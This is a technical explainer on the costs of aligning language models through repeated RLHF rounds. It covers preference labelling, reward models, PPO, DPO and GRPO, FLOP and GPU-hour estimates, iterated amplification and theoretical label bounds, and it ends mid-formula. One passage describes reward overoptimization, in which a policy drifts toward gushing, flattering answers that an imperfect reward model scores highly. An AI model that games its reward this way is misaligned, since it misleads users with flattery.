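# The compute and labelling cost of aligning AI models through repeated rounds of training and feedback

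## What a round of training and feedback consists of

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, a computer draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Aligning the model means shifting the probabilities until it gives the answers people want, which are useful, truthful and not harmful. Developers do this mainly by repeating a cycle in which the model writes answers, people or other models judge them, and the developer retrains the model on the judgments. Each round requires time on expensive chips, as well as wages if people do the judging.

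The cycle comes late in a model's training, after pretraining. In pretraining, the developer runs a vast body of text through the network and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to lower the average of $-\log \pi(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$, where $\pi$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The formula doesn't include what a user wants. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch, and points out that for many requests, such as one for a funny answer, nobody can write the user's goal as a formula to train on directly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the effect with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the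 governor of Florida, online gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI put through further training (post-training), gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

### One prompt, followed through

Take another of Lambert's prompts: a user has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking.

A pretrained model might continue the user's message instead of replying to it, so post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers, using the same loss as in pretraining but only on the answer's tokens. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, used about 10,000 such examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly synthetic. These examples give the model answers to imitate, but they don't include answers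 to avoid or indicate which of two passable answers is better.

Feedback begins with the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, writing two answers to the anxious user. The answers differ because the computer draws each token at random. One briskly recommends practice, sleep and less overthinking. The other first acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run and one or two points to remember.

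A judge now says which of the two answers is better, which produces a preference label. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reason for asking for a comparison, which is that people find it easier to choose between two answers than to give one an accurate absolute score. Labellers often answer on a scale of five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. The resulting label carries at most one bit of information, though it may have taken someone several minutes of reading. Lambert stresses in *Preference Data* that the winning answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown.

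*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes this step at scale: OpenAI had labellers compare its models' outputs on prompts from its programming interface, then used their preferences as the reward for fine-tuning GPT-3. But training needs scores for far more answers than people can read, and so the developer fits a reward model to the labels. This is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry formula, an old model of pairwise contests, ties the numbers to the labels:

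$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the warm answer scores 1.5 and the brisk one 0.5, the formula predicts that labellers will prefer the warm one 73% of the time. Training lowers the loss $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss here is 0.31 if the labeller chose the warm answer and 1.31 if not. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score for the same prompt.

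Last, the developer updates the policy, raising the probability of answers with high scores. The objective has two terms:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Both averages are over answers that the policy generates. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model it started from. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that is 100 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model loses about 0.46 from its score. Without a penalty like this, training can produce a policy that repeats phrases, inserts stray characters or suddenly switches language, because odd text sometimes scores well.

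### PPO, DPO and GRPO

There are several ways to carry out that last step, and they make different demands on memory and data.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method behind InstructGPT, keeps four models loaded, as Dong and colleagues count them: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a critic, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The gap between the reward obtained and the critic's prediction is the advantage $A$. For each token, PPO maximizes

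$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a good token stops gaining once it is 20% more probable than before. Each batch of answers therefore supports only a few updates (one to four is common) before the policy must write new ones. PPO's data are prompts and a steady supply of fresh answers. The labels enter only through the reward model.

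Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with both the reward model and the fresh answers. Its starting point is that the objective $J$ has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, in which $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r=h(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$, where $h(y)$ is short for $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under $\pi^*$ and its probability under the reference. The awkward $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. With the policy in training put in the place of $\pi^*$, what remains is a loss on the policy alone:

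$$-\log\sigma\big(h(y_c)-h(y_r)\big)$$

DPO keeps two models in memory, the one being trained and a reference, or only the first if the developer runs the reference over the dataset beforehand and stores its probabilities. It trains on labelled pairs, which can come from any source. Lambert reports that DPO performs slightly worse than the reinforcement learning methods in comparisons, but that many teams use it anyway because it is much simpler to run.

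Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, keeps PPO's clipping but drops the critic. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of four are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, even though generating the answers used compute. The policy, the reference model and whatever supplies the reward must still be loaded. For mathematics or code, the reward can be verifiable, meaning that it comes from checking the final answer or running tests. Many developers of reasoning models also leave out the KL penalty, and with it the reference model, so the policy is the only large model left. GRPO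 saves memory, and a verifiable reward also saves labels, but GRPO usually uses more compute for generation because it needs many answers per prompt.

### Why developers repeat the round

Suppose the labels for the anxious speaker, and for thousands like them, mostly favour warmth. The reward model learns to score warm answers highly, and training on those scores makes the policy warm. Once all its answers are warm, the useful distinctions are whether the advice is sound and whether reassurance has become flattery. The reward model's training data held few comparisons of that sort, because the old policy seldom produced such answers. It may well score a gushing answer above a sound one, and further training would then make the policy more gushing.

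Chaudhari and colleagues explain that a reward model trained on limited feedback assigns wrong values to inputs unlike those in its training set. The policy moves a long way from that set. Dong and colleagues cite a measurement from Anthropic's early work on Claude, in which answers became on average more than $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times as probable under the trained policy as under the starting one. Over an answer of 250 tokens that is only about 10% per token, but it means the first batch of labels covered almost none of what the policy now writes. Beyond some point the reward-model score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimization. A heavier KL penalty delays this by holding the policy back. Another round adds labels on the new answers, which lets the policy keep moving.

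Developers can collect those labels on three schedules. On an offline schedule, they collect every label before training. The policy may still generate new answers for a reward model to score, as in PPO, but the human judgments used to train the reward model stay fixed. On a periodic schedule, the current policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, judges label them, and the developer retrains on the old and new labels, then repeats the process. (Dong and colleagues call this "online iterative" RLHF, although the policy doesn't change while the labels are being collected.) On an online schedule, judging and retraining run continuously at the same time. The 2017 experiments that launched the method already worked this way. People compared clips of agents playing Atari games, and the reward predictor kept learning from new comparisons while the agent trained.

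A periodic schedule is the practical choice with human labellers, because data companies deliver labels in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks in a typical contract. Lambert warns that labels often become outdated if a team cannot use them in training immediately. A model acting as judge can keep pace with training, and verifiable rewards are inherently online because the same check works on every new answer.

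It is not well established how much the labelled answers need to come from the current version of the model. Lambert thinks labels on the current model's own answers matter a good deal for RLHF but concedes that the need is poorly documented. As a partial counterexample, the teams behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two open models from 2025, built DPO data in which a large Qwen model wrote every chosen answer and a tiny one wrote every rejected answer, so none came from the model being trained. They drew on the theory that the contrast between the two answers in a pair matters more than which model wrote them.

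### What the money buys

Each round has five costs: generation, feedback, training, evaluation and waiting time.

Generation, in which the model writes answers, takes more compute with reasoning models, which can use 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or more on one problem. Feedback requires paying a labeller or using compute to run a judging model or a check. Training covers every update to the policy, reward model and critic, including runs that developers throw away. For supervised fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, the Allen Institute for AI tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, and kept the best result. Merging, checking and evaluating the candidates took about another 12 hours. Evaluation uses a lot of compute partly because scores are noisy, so the team ran one coding benchmark ten times per model to get a steady figure.

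Waiting time is the easiest part to overlook. If all the chips must wait for the longest answer in a batch to finish, most of them can stand idle for much of the step. Labels that don't arrive until the following week add to the wait, as do crashes. The first reinforcement learning runs for the same model took about five days, of which at least one was lost to instability.

Compute is measured in FLOP or GPU-hours. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one addition or multiplication on a chip, and a GPU-hour is one GPU occupied for one hour, whether or not it is busy. A chip with a peak of $10^{15}$ operations a second performs $1.44\times10^{18}$ FLOP in a GPU-hour if it averages 40% of that peak, and half as many for the same rent if it averages 20%. Counts in FLOP leave out waiting time, while GPU-hours include it but depend on the type of chip. The Allen Institute used about 113,000 GPU-hours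 when it extended its best Olmo 3 run by 21 days on 224 GPUs. Such figures cover only the final run. Lambert estimates that working out the recipe beforehand can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs.

That Olmo extension used verifiable rewards, so its cost is mostly for training skill in mathematics, code and reasoning, whereas the labels on the anxious speaker's answers train conduct. Both kinds of training use the same methods, and developers often combine them. The last stage of DeepSeek R1's training, for example, mixed reasoning problems scored by checks with general requests scored by reward models, and a GPU-hour total for a stage like that doesn't show how much went to alignment. Even a single label can mix the two, since someone who prefers one answer to a programming question may have liked its tone or may have noticed that the code in the other answer would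 not run.

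## How compute costs add up over repeated rounds

A developer can estimate the compute for a round in advance from the sizes of the models and the number of tokens they process. The same formulas apply whether the round trains a model's conduct or its skills.

### What one token costs

Almost all the computation in a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, consists of multiplying numbers by parameters and adding the results. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. A forward pass, which turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token, therefore takes about $2N$ FLOP per token in a model with $N$ parameters. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about $4N$ more. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put the total at about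 $6N$ per training token, and most later estimates start from that figure. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, $N$ counts only the parameters each token uses.

Scoring an answer takes one forward pass over it, or $2N$ per token. Generating it also takes $2N$ per token, because the computer keeps the intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory (the KV cache) instead of recomputing them.

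The $2N$ rule leaves out attention, the step that combines each token with the ones before it. According to Kaplan and colleagues, attention adds $2\,n_{\text{layer}}\,n_{\text{ctx}}\,d_{\text{model}}$ operations per token for a network with $n_{\text{layer}}$ layers of width $d_{\text{model}}$ and a text of $n_{\text{ctx}}$ tokens. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers of width 8,192, this is about 1% of $2N$ when the text is 1,000 tokens long and 30% when it is 32,000 tokens long.

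### What one round costs

Suppose the policy has $N$ parameters and the reward model $R$. In one round the policy writes $A$ tokens of answers for labellers to compare, the reward model trains on $S$ tokens of labelled answers, and the policy then generates $U$ tokens of rollouts, on which it trains. With a reference model the same size as the policy, the compute is

$$C=\underbrace{2N(A+U)}_{\text{generation}}+\underbrace{2RU}_{\text{feedback}}+\underbrace{6RS+8NU}_{\text{learning}}$$

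The $8N$ consists of $6N$ for updating the policy and $2N$ for running the reference model. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) uses a similar three-part split in its experiments. Labellers' wages are an additional cost. If a model with $M$ parameters judges instead, it adds $2M$ for every token it reads.

When the policy and reward model are the same size, each rollout token takes $12N$ FLOPs. PPO needs more because it also runs and trains a critic. *RPEG* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) lists six model runs in a PPO step: the policy generates a response, the reward model, reference and critic each process it, and then the policy and critic are each trained. A critic as large as the policy adds $2N$ for processing the response and $6N$ for training, for a total of $20N$. A verifiable reward saves the reward model's $2N$, and leaving out the reference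 saves another $2N$, so GRPO on mathematics problems can take as little as $8N$. Each further training pass over the same batch adds $6N$ for the policy, and the same again for a critic.

Published totals are hard to compare because researchers count different things. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) puts GRPO at $10N$ per token, with $2N$ for generation, $2N$ for the reference model and $6N$ for the update. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) also gives $10N$, but it has no reference model and instead counts $2N$ for a second pass over each finished answer, which recomputes the token probabilities that the update needs. A run with both takes $12N$, as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes. *Neural Thickets* (2026) gives 8 units for GRPO with a reference model and 14 for PPO, because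 it counts a single forward pass where the others count one for generation and another for training. Two papers can therefore differ by half in the FLOP they report for the same run. None of these GRPO counts includes a reward model.

Feedback can take up a large share of the compute. In on-policy distillation, a larger teacher model gives a student model feedback on every token the student generates. This takes $10N_s+2N_t$ FLOPs per token, where $N_s$ and $N_t$ are the student's and teacher's parameter counts. If the teacher is ten times the student's size, feedback accounts for two-thirds of the compute.

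DPO has a much shorter bill: $6N$ per token of labelled answers, plus $2N$ for the reference.

### How retraining compounds

Most of these costs repeat each round, but retraining from scratch on a growing dataset costs more each time.

Suppose each of $K$ rounds brings $D$ new labels, and the developer retrains the reward model from scratch every time on all the labels so far. It trains on $D$ labels in round one, $2D$ in round two and $KD$ in the last, so the total is

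$$D+2D+\dots+KD=\frac{D\,K(K+1)}{2}$$

If the developer had kept the previous reward model and trained it only on the new labels, the total would be $DK$. Starting from scratch each round multiplies this total by $(K+1)/2$, which is 3 for five rounds and 10.5 for twenty.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe this procedure among several others in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They start the reward model from the same base in every round. When they pool all the labels, each round's training cost grows in proportion to the round number, so the total cost grows quadratically, as described above. They also tried two ways of avoiding this growth: using only the newest labels, and drawing a fixed-size sample from all the rounds.

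Fixing the total number of labels separates the effect of more rounds from the effect of more labels. If the developer buys $T$ labels in all and splits them evenly across $K$ rounds, then $D=T/K$ and the reward model trains on $T(K+1)/2$ labels, counting each label every time it is reused. For 250,000 labels, that means 250,000 with one round, 750,000 with five and 3.25 million with 25, while the labelling bill stays the same.

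Policy training can compound in the same way. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes periodic RLHF, in which both the reward model and the policy return to their initial parameters each round and train on everything gathered so far. The team used 200,000 prompts with one simulated label each and retrained after every 25,600, which makes about eight rounds and roughly 4.5 times the training of a single pass. They call the approach "computationally onerous" when the rounds are short, which is consistent with the formula. Their alternative updates both models after every batch of 64 labels, or 3,125 times in all. Retraining from the initial parameters that often would take more than 1,500 times the training of a single pass, so updates this frequent are feasible only if they are incremental.

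If the policy restarts from the fine-tuned model each round but always trains on the same number of rollouts, its cost grows only in proportion to $K$. The developer loses the progress made in earlier rounds, except for what the better reward model carries over.

### A worked example

In this example, a developer runs five rounds of training and feedback with a policy and a reward model of 70 billion parameters each. In each round, people compare 50,000 pairs of answers, and each answer with its prompt is 1,000 tokens long. The developer retrains the reward model from scratch on all the labels collected so far, in one pass. The policy then generates 8 rollouts of 1,000 tokens for each of 100,000 prompts, and the developer trains it on them once, using a reference model but no critic.

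| Step | Tokens per round | FLOP per token | FLOP over five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing answers to compare | 0.1 billion | $2N$ | $0.07\times10^{21}$ |
| Training the reward model | 0.1 billion × round number | $6N$ | $0.63\times10^{21}$ |
| Writing rollouts | 0.8 billion | $2N$ | $0.56\times10^{21}$ |
| Scoring rollouts | 0.8 billion | $2N$ | $0.56\times10^{21}$ |
| Running the reference model | 0.8 billion | $2N$ | $0.56\times10^{21}$ |
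| Updating the policy | 0.8 billion | $6N$ | $1.68\times10^{21}$ |
| Total | | | $4.06\times10^{21}$ |

The five rounds take about 2,800 H100-hours, assuming an Nvidia H100 averages $4\times10^{14}$ FLOP per second, about 40% of its peak. That is a normal speed for pretraining. Meta's H100s ran at 3.8 to $4.3\times10^{14}$ when it trained its 405-billion-parameter model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and the chips used for *Deep Ignorance* (2025) averaged $5.6\times10^{14}$. In mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The compute therefore costs about $7,700 at the transaction price, or just under $10,000 at the advertised rate.

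The five rounds also use 250,000 labels. If each label costs $1, the labelling costs $250,000, more than thirty times as much as the compute. The $1 price is an assumption, and real prices vary widely. At about 3 cents a label, the labelling and the compute would cost the same.

Changing the recipe moves the compute figure a good deal without threatening that ranking:

- Updating the reward model incrementally saves $0.42\times10^{21}$ FLOP, about a tenth of the total and worth some $800. Retraining would only overtake the cost of the rollouts after 31 rounds.
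- Going through the labels five times instead of once, as Wolf and colleagues did with much smaller reward models, raises that line of the table to $3.15\times10^{21}$, nearly as much as all the rollout work.
- A critic of 70 billion parameters adds $2.24\times10^{21}$, or 55%.
- If the policy also starts over each round and trains on rollouts for all the prompts so far, the total rises to $10.8\times10^{21}$ FLOP, or 7,500 hours.
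- DPO, with the answers written afresh each round and the policy trained only on the new pairs, needs $0.35\times10^{21}$, less than a tenth of the original.

The 2,800 hours cover only a final run without interruptions. Lambert's multiplier of 10 to 100 for working out the recipe would put the compute cost of the whole project between $77,000 and $770,000. The experiments before the final run may therefore push the compute cost above the labelling bill.

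### Longer rollouts and slower chips

If the rollouts grow to 32,000 tokens, as they might for a model learning to reason at length, and nothing else changes, the labels still cost $250,000. The rollout compute grows 32-fold by the simple rule, and the attention term adds another 30%, so the total reaches $1.4\times10^{23}$ FLOP, or about 97,500 H100-hours, which cost $267,000. Reward-model training falls to less than half a percent of the compute. Labels and compute now cost about the same, and the price per label at which the two costs are equal rises from 3 cents to $1.07.

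Even that is too low, because no developer generates long answers at $4\times10^{14}$ FLOP per second. Pretraining reaches such speeds by processing many tokens at once, but a policy has to write an answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the one before. For every new token, the chip has to fetch all the parameters from its memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) calculates that, at two bytes per parameter, generating a single answer requires about one FLOP for each byte fetched. An H100 can perform about 295 FLOP in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so it runs at about a third of one percent of its peak.

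The usual remedy is to generate many answers at once, so that each read of the parameters serves all of them. With about 295 answers in progress, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the parameters. A batch of that size is realistic for short answers. But each answer also has its own KV cache, which the chip must read in full to generate each new token of that answer. In Llama 3 70B, the cache takes up 327,680 bytes per token, or about 10 gigabytes for a finished answer of 32,000 tokens.

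A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, of which the model's parameters take up 140 gigabytes. If the answers in progress average 16,000 tokens, about 95 fit in the remaining memory, and each generation step performs about 27 FLOP per byte fetched, which is 9% of peak at best. With generation at that speed and everything else at $4\times10^{14}$ FLOP per second per GPU, the run needs about 150,000 GPU-hours and costs roughly $420,000. Compute is now clearly the larger cost, though storing the parameters and caches at lower precision would reduce it again. Generation accounts for only a sixth of the FLOP in this run but almost half of the time, and *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports that it takes more than 68% of execution time in RLHF.

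Measurements on actual chips show the same pattern. In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) ran four open models on one H100 and read its hardware counters. In the main layers, utilization averaged 92% while the chip processed a prompt and 9.4% while it generated text. Even 9.4% overstates the useful work. The chip multiplies in blocks of 64 rows, with one row for each answer in progress, and the counter treats the whole block as work even though at least seven-eighths of it is empty with eight answers or fewer. A training run would use much larger batches. At 32 answers, one model's counter showed 72%, but half of each block was still empty.

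Scoring and training don't have this problem, because the answer is already complete and the network can process all of its tokens in parallel. A FLOP therefore costs more in generation than in training, sometimes several times more.

### Feedback that takes many model calls

So far, each judgment has come from either a person or a single reading by a model. A 70-billion-parameter judge that reads two 1,000-token answers uses $2.8\times10^{14}$ FLOP, which takes an H100 under a second and costs about a twentieth of a cent. But some questions are too large for one reading. For example, neither a person nor a model can reliably judge at a glance which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, because the answer depends on routes, construction costs, maintenance and many other factors.

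The transit example comes from *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), which proposed iterated amplification. A human judge breaks the question into smaller ones, gives each to a copy of the model in training, and combines the replies into an answer. The judge and the copies together should do better than the model alone, so the developer trains the model to imitate their joint answers. In the next round, the judge uses copies of the improved model, and the process repeats.

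To get the same depth of thought directly, a judge would consult $m$ copies of the model, each copy would consult $m$ more, and so on through $d$ levels, so one label would take about $m^d$ calls. With $m=5$ and $d=6$ that is 15,625 calls, or about $8 of compute per label if each call costs as much as the reading above. In each round of iterated amplification, the judge makes only about $m$ calls per label. Training then distils the result into the model (teaches it to give the same answer in one step), so a single call in the next round replaces a whole branch of calls. At five calls per label, six rounds take 30 calls instead of 15,625, plus the cost of training on the labels in each round.

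In one of the experiments, the model sees a table showing where each of 64 items moves in a shuffle, and has to say where an item ends up after many repetitions of the shuffle. To answer for 32 repetitions, the judge asks where the item is after 16, then where an item starting from that position is after another 16. Splitting each question this way until it covers a single repetition takes 32 look-ups in the table. Once the model has learned to answer for 16 repetitions, the judge needs only two calls to the model.

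Christiano and colleagues trained models on five puzzles of this kind and reached nearly the same accuracy as ordinary training on correct answers, with at worst a modest slowdown. Each consultation took between 3 and 10 calls to the model and to a second network that had learned to imitate the judge. They reused each result for about ten training passes, so computation per question only about doubled. Their method needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to break a question down, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program stood in for the human judge, and all five tasks tested skill, so the experiments offer no evidence on whether people can break down real questions, let alone questions about how a model should behave.

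The move from $m^d$ calls to about $m$ per round also depends on how accurately the model learns each round's answers. If it learns them imperfectly, the next judge consults copies that are slightly wrong. In the experiments, the trained model was always less accurate than the judge and copies it imitated. At the next level of difficulty, the judge and copies were slightly less accurate than the model had been at the level below, because several replies had to be right at once. These losses were small, but they can be larger. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time, the judge needs five independent replies, and one wrong reply makes its answer wrong. Accuracy then falls to 95% after one round, 78% after two and 28% after three, even if the model learns every answer perfectly. In general, accuracy after $d$ rounds is $0.99^{m^d}$, so errors still compound over $m^d$ replies even though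 distillation reduces the number of calls.

A judge who can spot bad replies, or who asks several copies the same question, can slow this down, but doing so increases $m$. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which, as a further safeguard, the judge and copies also inspect the model at intervals during training. Each inspection requires its own calls, in addition to the $m$ calls for each label.

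## What theory says about how many labels and rounds are needed

The numbers of labels and rounds are inputs to the cost formulas. How many of each a developer needs depends largely on coverage, which is how well the labelled answers represent those the trained policy should write. Theorists have proved guarantees that a method succeeds with a certain number of labels, and lower bounds, which are cases where a method fails with fewer. In these proofs, a label is a comparison between two answers, so the results apply to both conduct and skill.

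### Why rare answers need so many labels

Suppose the starting policy writes an especially good kind of answer once in 10,000 tries, and its other answers are all equally ordinary. The good answer's true reward is higher by 1, so by the Bradley-Terry formula it wins 73% of its comparisons with ordinary ones. About 50 such comparisons would show fairly reliably that people prefer it. But if both answers in every pair come from the starting policy, only one pair in 5,000 includes the good answer. A developer labelling a fixed dataset of these pairs would need about 250,000 labels to get 50 comparisons that include it.

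Suppose the developer stops after 25,000 labels and retrains. About five of those labels involve the good answer, and it probably wins four. A reward model fitted to these results scores it about 1.4 higher than the others. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the policy that maximizes $J$ produces it 99% of the time. For the next round, the developer pairs an answer from the new policy with one from the old, so nearly every label compares the good answer with an ordinary one. The remaining 45 comparisons take about 45 labels, and the total is a tenth of what the fixed dataset needed. If the early wins had been luck, the same 45 labels would probably have revealed that.

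The saving depends on finding the good answer in the first round. A first round of 500 labels would have had a 90% chance of missing it, and training on those labels would then not have made the new policy more likely to produce it.

The usual measure of coverage is the largest value of $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$, where $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the labelled answers and $\pi$ is the policy the developer wants. In the example, the ideal policy writes the good answer 69% of the time, so the ratio is about 6,900. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* that with a fixed dataset of $n$ labels, the error shrinks as $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is a related coefficient, so the number of labels needed for a given error grows in proportion to $C$. They expect $C$ to be enormous for language models. They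 cite the factor of $e^{25}$ from Anthropic's early work and their own measurement of a KL divergence of 456 between two of Google's Gemma models, one of which might supply training answers for the other.

### Fresh answers without fresh labels

PPO and DPO can start from the same fixed labels, but they need different kinds of coverage. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO needs global coverage, which means that the ratio of a policy's probability of giving an answer to the reference model's probability stays below some constant for every possible policy. Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs only local coverage, where this holds for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Both guarantees assume that the learned rewards are accurate on average for answers like the labelled ones, and the reinforcement learning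 guarantee also assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded.

A case with three possible answers shows how DPO can fail. The reference model generates only the first two, so the labels cover only those. A policy can move a little probability from both to the third answer and still fit the labels almost perfectly. The KL penalty for generating an answer that the reference model never generates is infinite, but DPO doesn't incur it because its loss is computed only on answers in the dataset. PPO samples answers from the current policy, so the penalty applies as soon as the third answer appears. Real language models give every text some probability, so the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's is finite, but it can still be extremely large.

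The "online data" in the title are these fresh answers, so the better guarantee requires extra compute but no new human labels. Song and colleagues also tried a hybrid that needs less compute, adding a KL penalty on fresh, unscored answers to DPO. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the GPT-4-judged win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. Even local coverage can be poor, though, because the ratio may grow exponentially with the KL divergence allowed, and improving coverage further requires new labels.

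### Fresh labels in a few large batches

Ye and colleagues study the periodic schedule, which collects a large batch of labels in each round. Xiong and colleagues had earlier proved guarantees for fixed data, fresh data and a mixture of the two, assuming that preferences follow a reward. Ye and colleagues drop that assumption, so people could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They instead seek a policy that no other policy beats by more than a small margin $\epsilon$.

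In each round, one policy writes the best answers it can according to the labels so far. A second policy writes answers whose comparison with the first policy's is as uncertain as possible, and judges compare the two. With $T$ rounds, the guarantee requires

$$m=\frac{18\,T\,\log(2T|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

labels per round, where $|\mathcal P|$ is the number of candidate preference models and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The number of rounds depends mainly on how complicated the preferences are, as measured by how often new answers can still surprise a model that fits the old ones. Greater precision mostly calls for larger batches: halving $\epsilon$ quadruples the labels per round.

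For a problem simple enough for five rounds, with a million candidate models, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 172,000 labels per round, or 860,000 in all. A neural network can represent far more than a million preference models, so these figures are not a realistic labelling budget. The proof also assumes that the true preferences are among the candidates and that the developer can compute both policies exactly. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues replaced the second policy with the best of four answers from the first.

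### Whether exploration can be deliberate

Ordinary sampling may never find a good answer that the policy rarely writes. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a version of DPO that adds one freshly labelled pair per round. Even with only two possible answers, a badly chosen starting policy leaves a fixed chance that every policy stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable value of $J$ for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. This is about 260 rounds when $\beta$ is 0.02 and 134,000 when it is 0.01. The best $\beta$ settings reported for InstructGPT fall within this range. The conclusion also holds for DPO trained in batches or on fixed data.

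Their remedy, XPO, relies on optimism: the policy treats uncertain answers as being as good as the labels allow. Either the guess is right, or the resulting labels correct it. XPO adds one term to the DPO loss that discourages answers typical of the starting model, and it compares each new answer with one from that model. (Google DeepMind has tested another form of deliberate exploration with simulated labels.) Leaving out some factors, XPO needs about

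$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2}$$

labels, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures coverage by the best dataset anyone could have chosen, whereas earlier online guarantees, including those of Xiong and colleagues, depend on coverage by the starting model. In the two-answer case $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most 2, because a dataset with equal numbers of both answers covers everything. The omitted factors include $e^{4R}$, where $R$ is the range of possible rewards, and with $R=2$ this alone is about 3,000. The guarantee also requires the best policy to be among the candidates and the developer to solve a difficult optimization problem exactly.

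Li and Yan (2025) argue in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that optimistic methods can select the wrong comparisons. One such method, VPO, draws both answers from the current policy. Li and Yan construct a case with one good answer and two equally poor ones. If the good answer isn't in the first pair, how the poor answers compare with it remains uncertain. VPO therefore keeps sampling the poor answers, but comparing them with each other doesn't reduce that uncertainty. With probability at least 16%, the policy remains at least 0.5 below the best for $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. For $r_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that is about 11,000 rounds.

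Comparing new answers with the starting model's, as XPO does, has a different weakness. If the starting model almost always writes something terrible, every new answer wins, so the labels don't distinguish better new answers from worse ones. Li and Yan prove that this can also last for exponentially many rounds, although they guarantee only a loss of at least 0.01 with probability at least 1/64. Their result is compatible with Xie and colleagues' theorem, which already depends exponentially on the reward range.

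Li and Yan propose comparing answers from the current policy with answers from the previous one, so that the standard of comparison improves over time. They measure regret, the sum over all rounds of how far each policy falls short of the best, and prove that it grows as

$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

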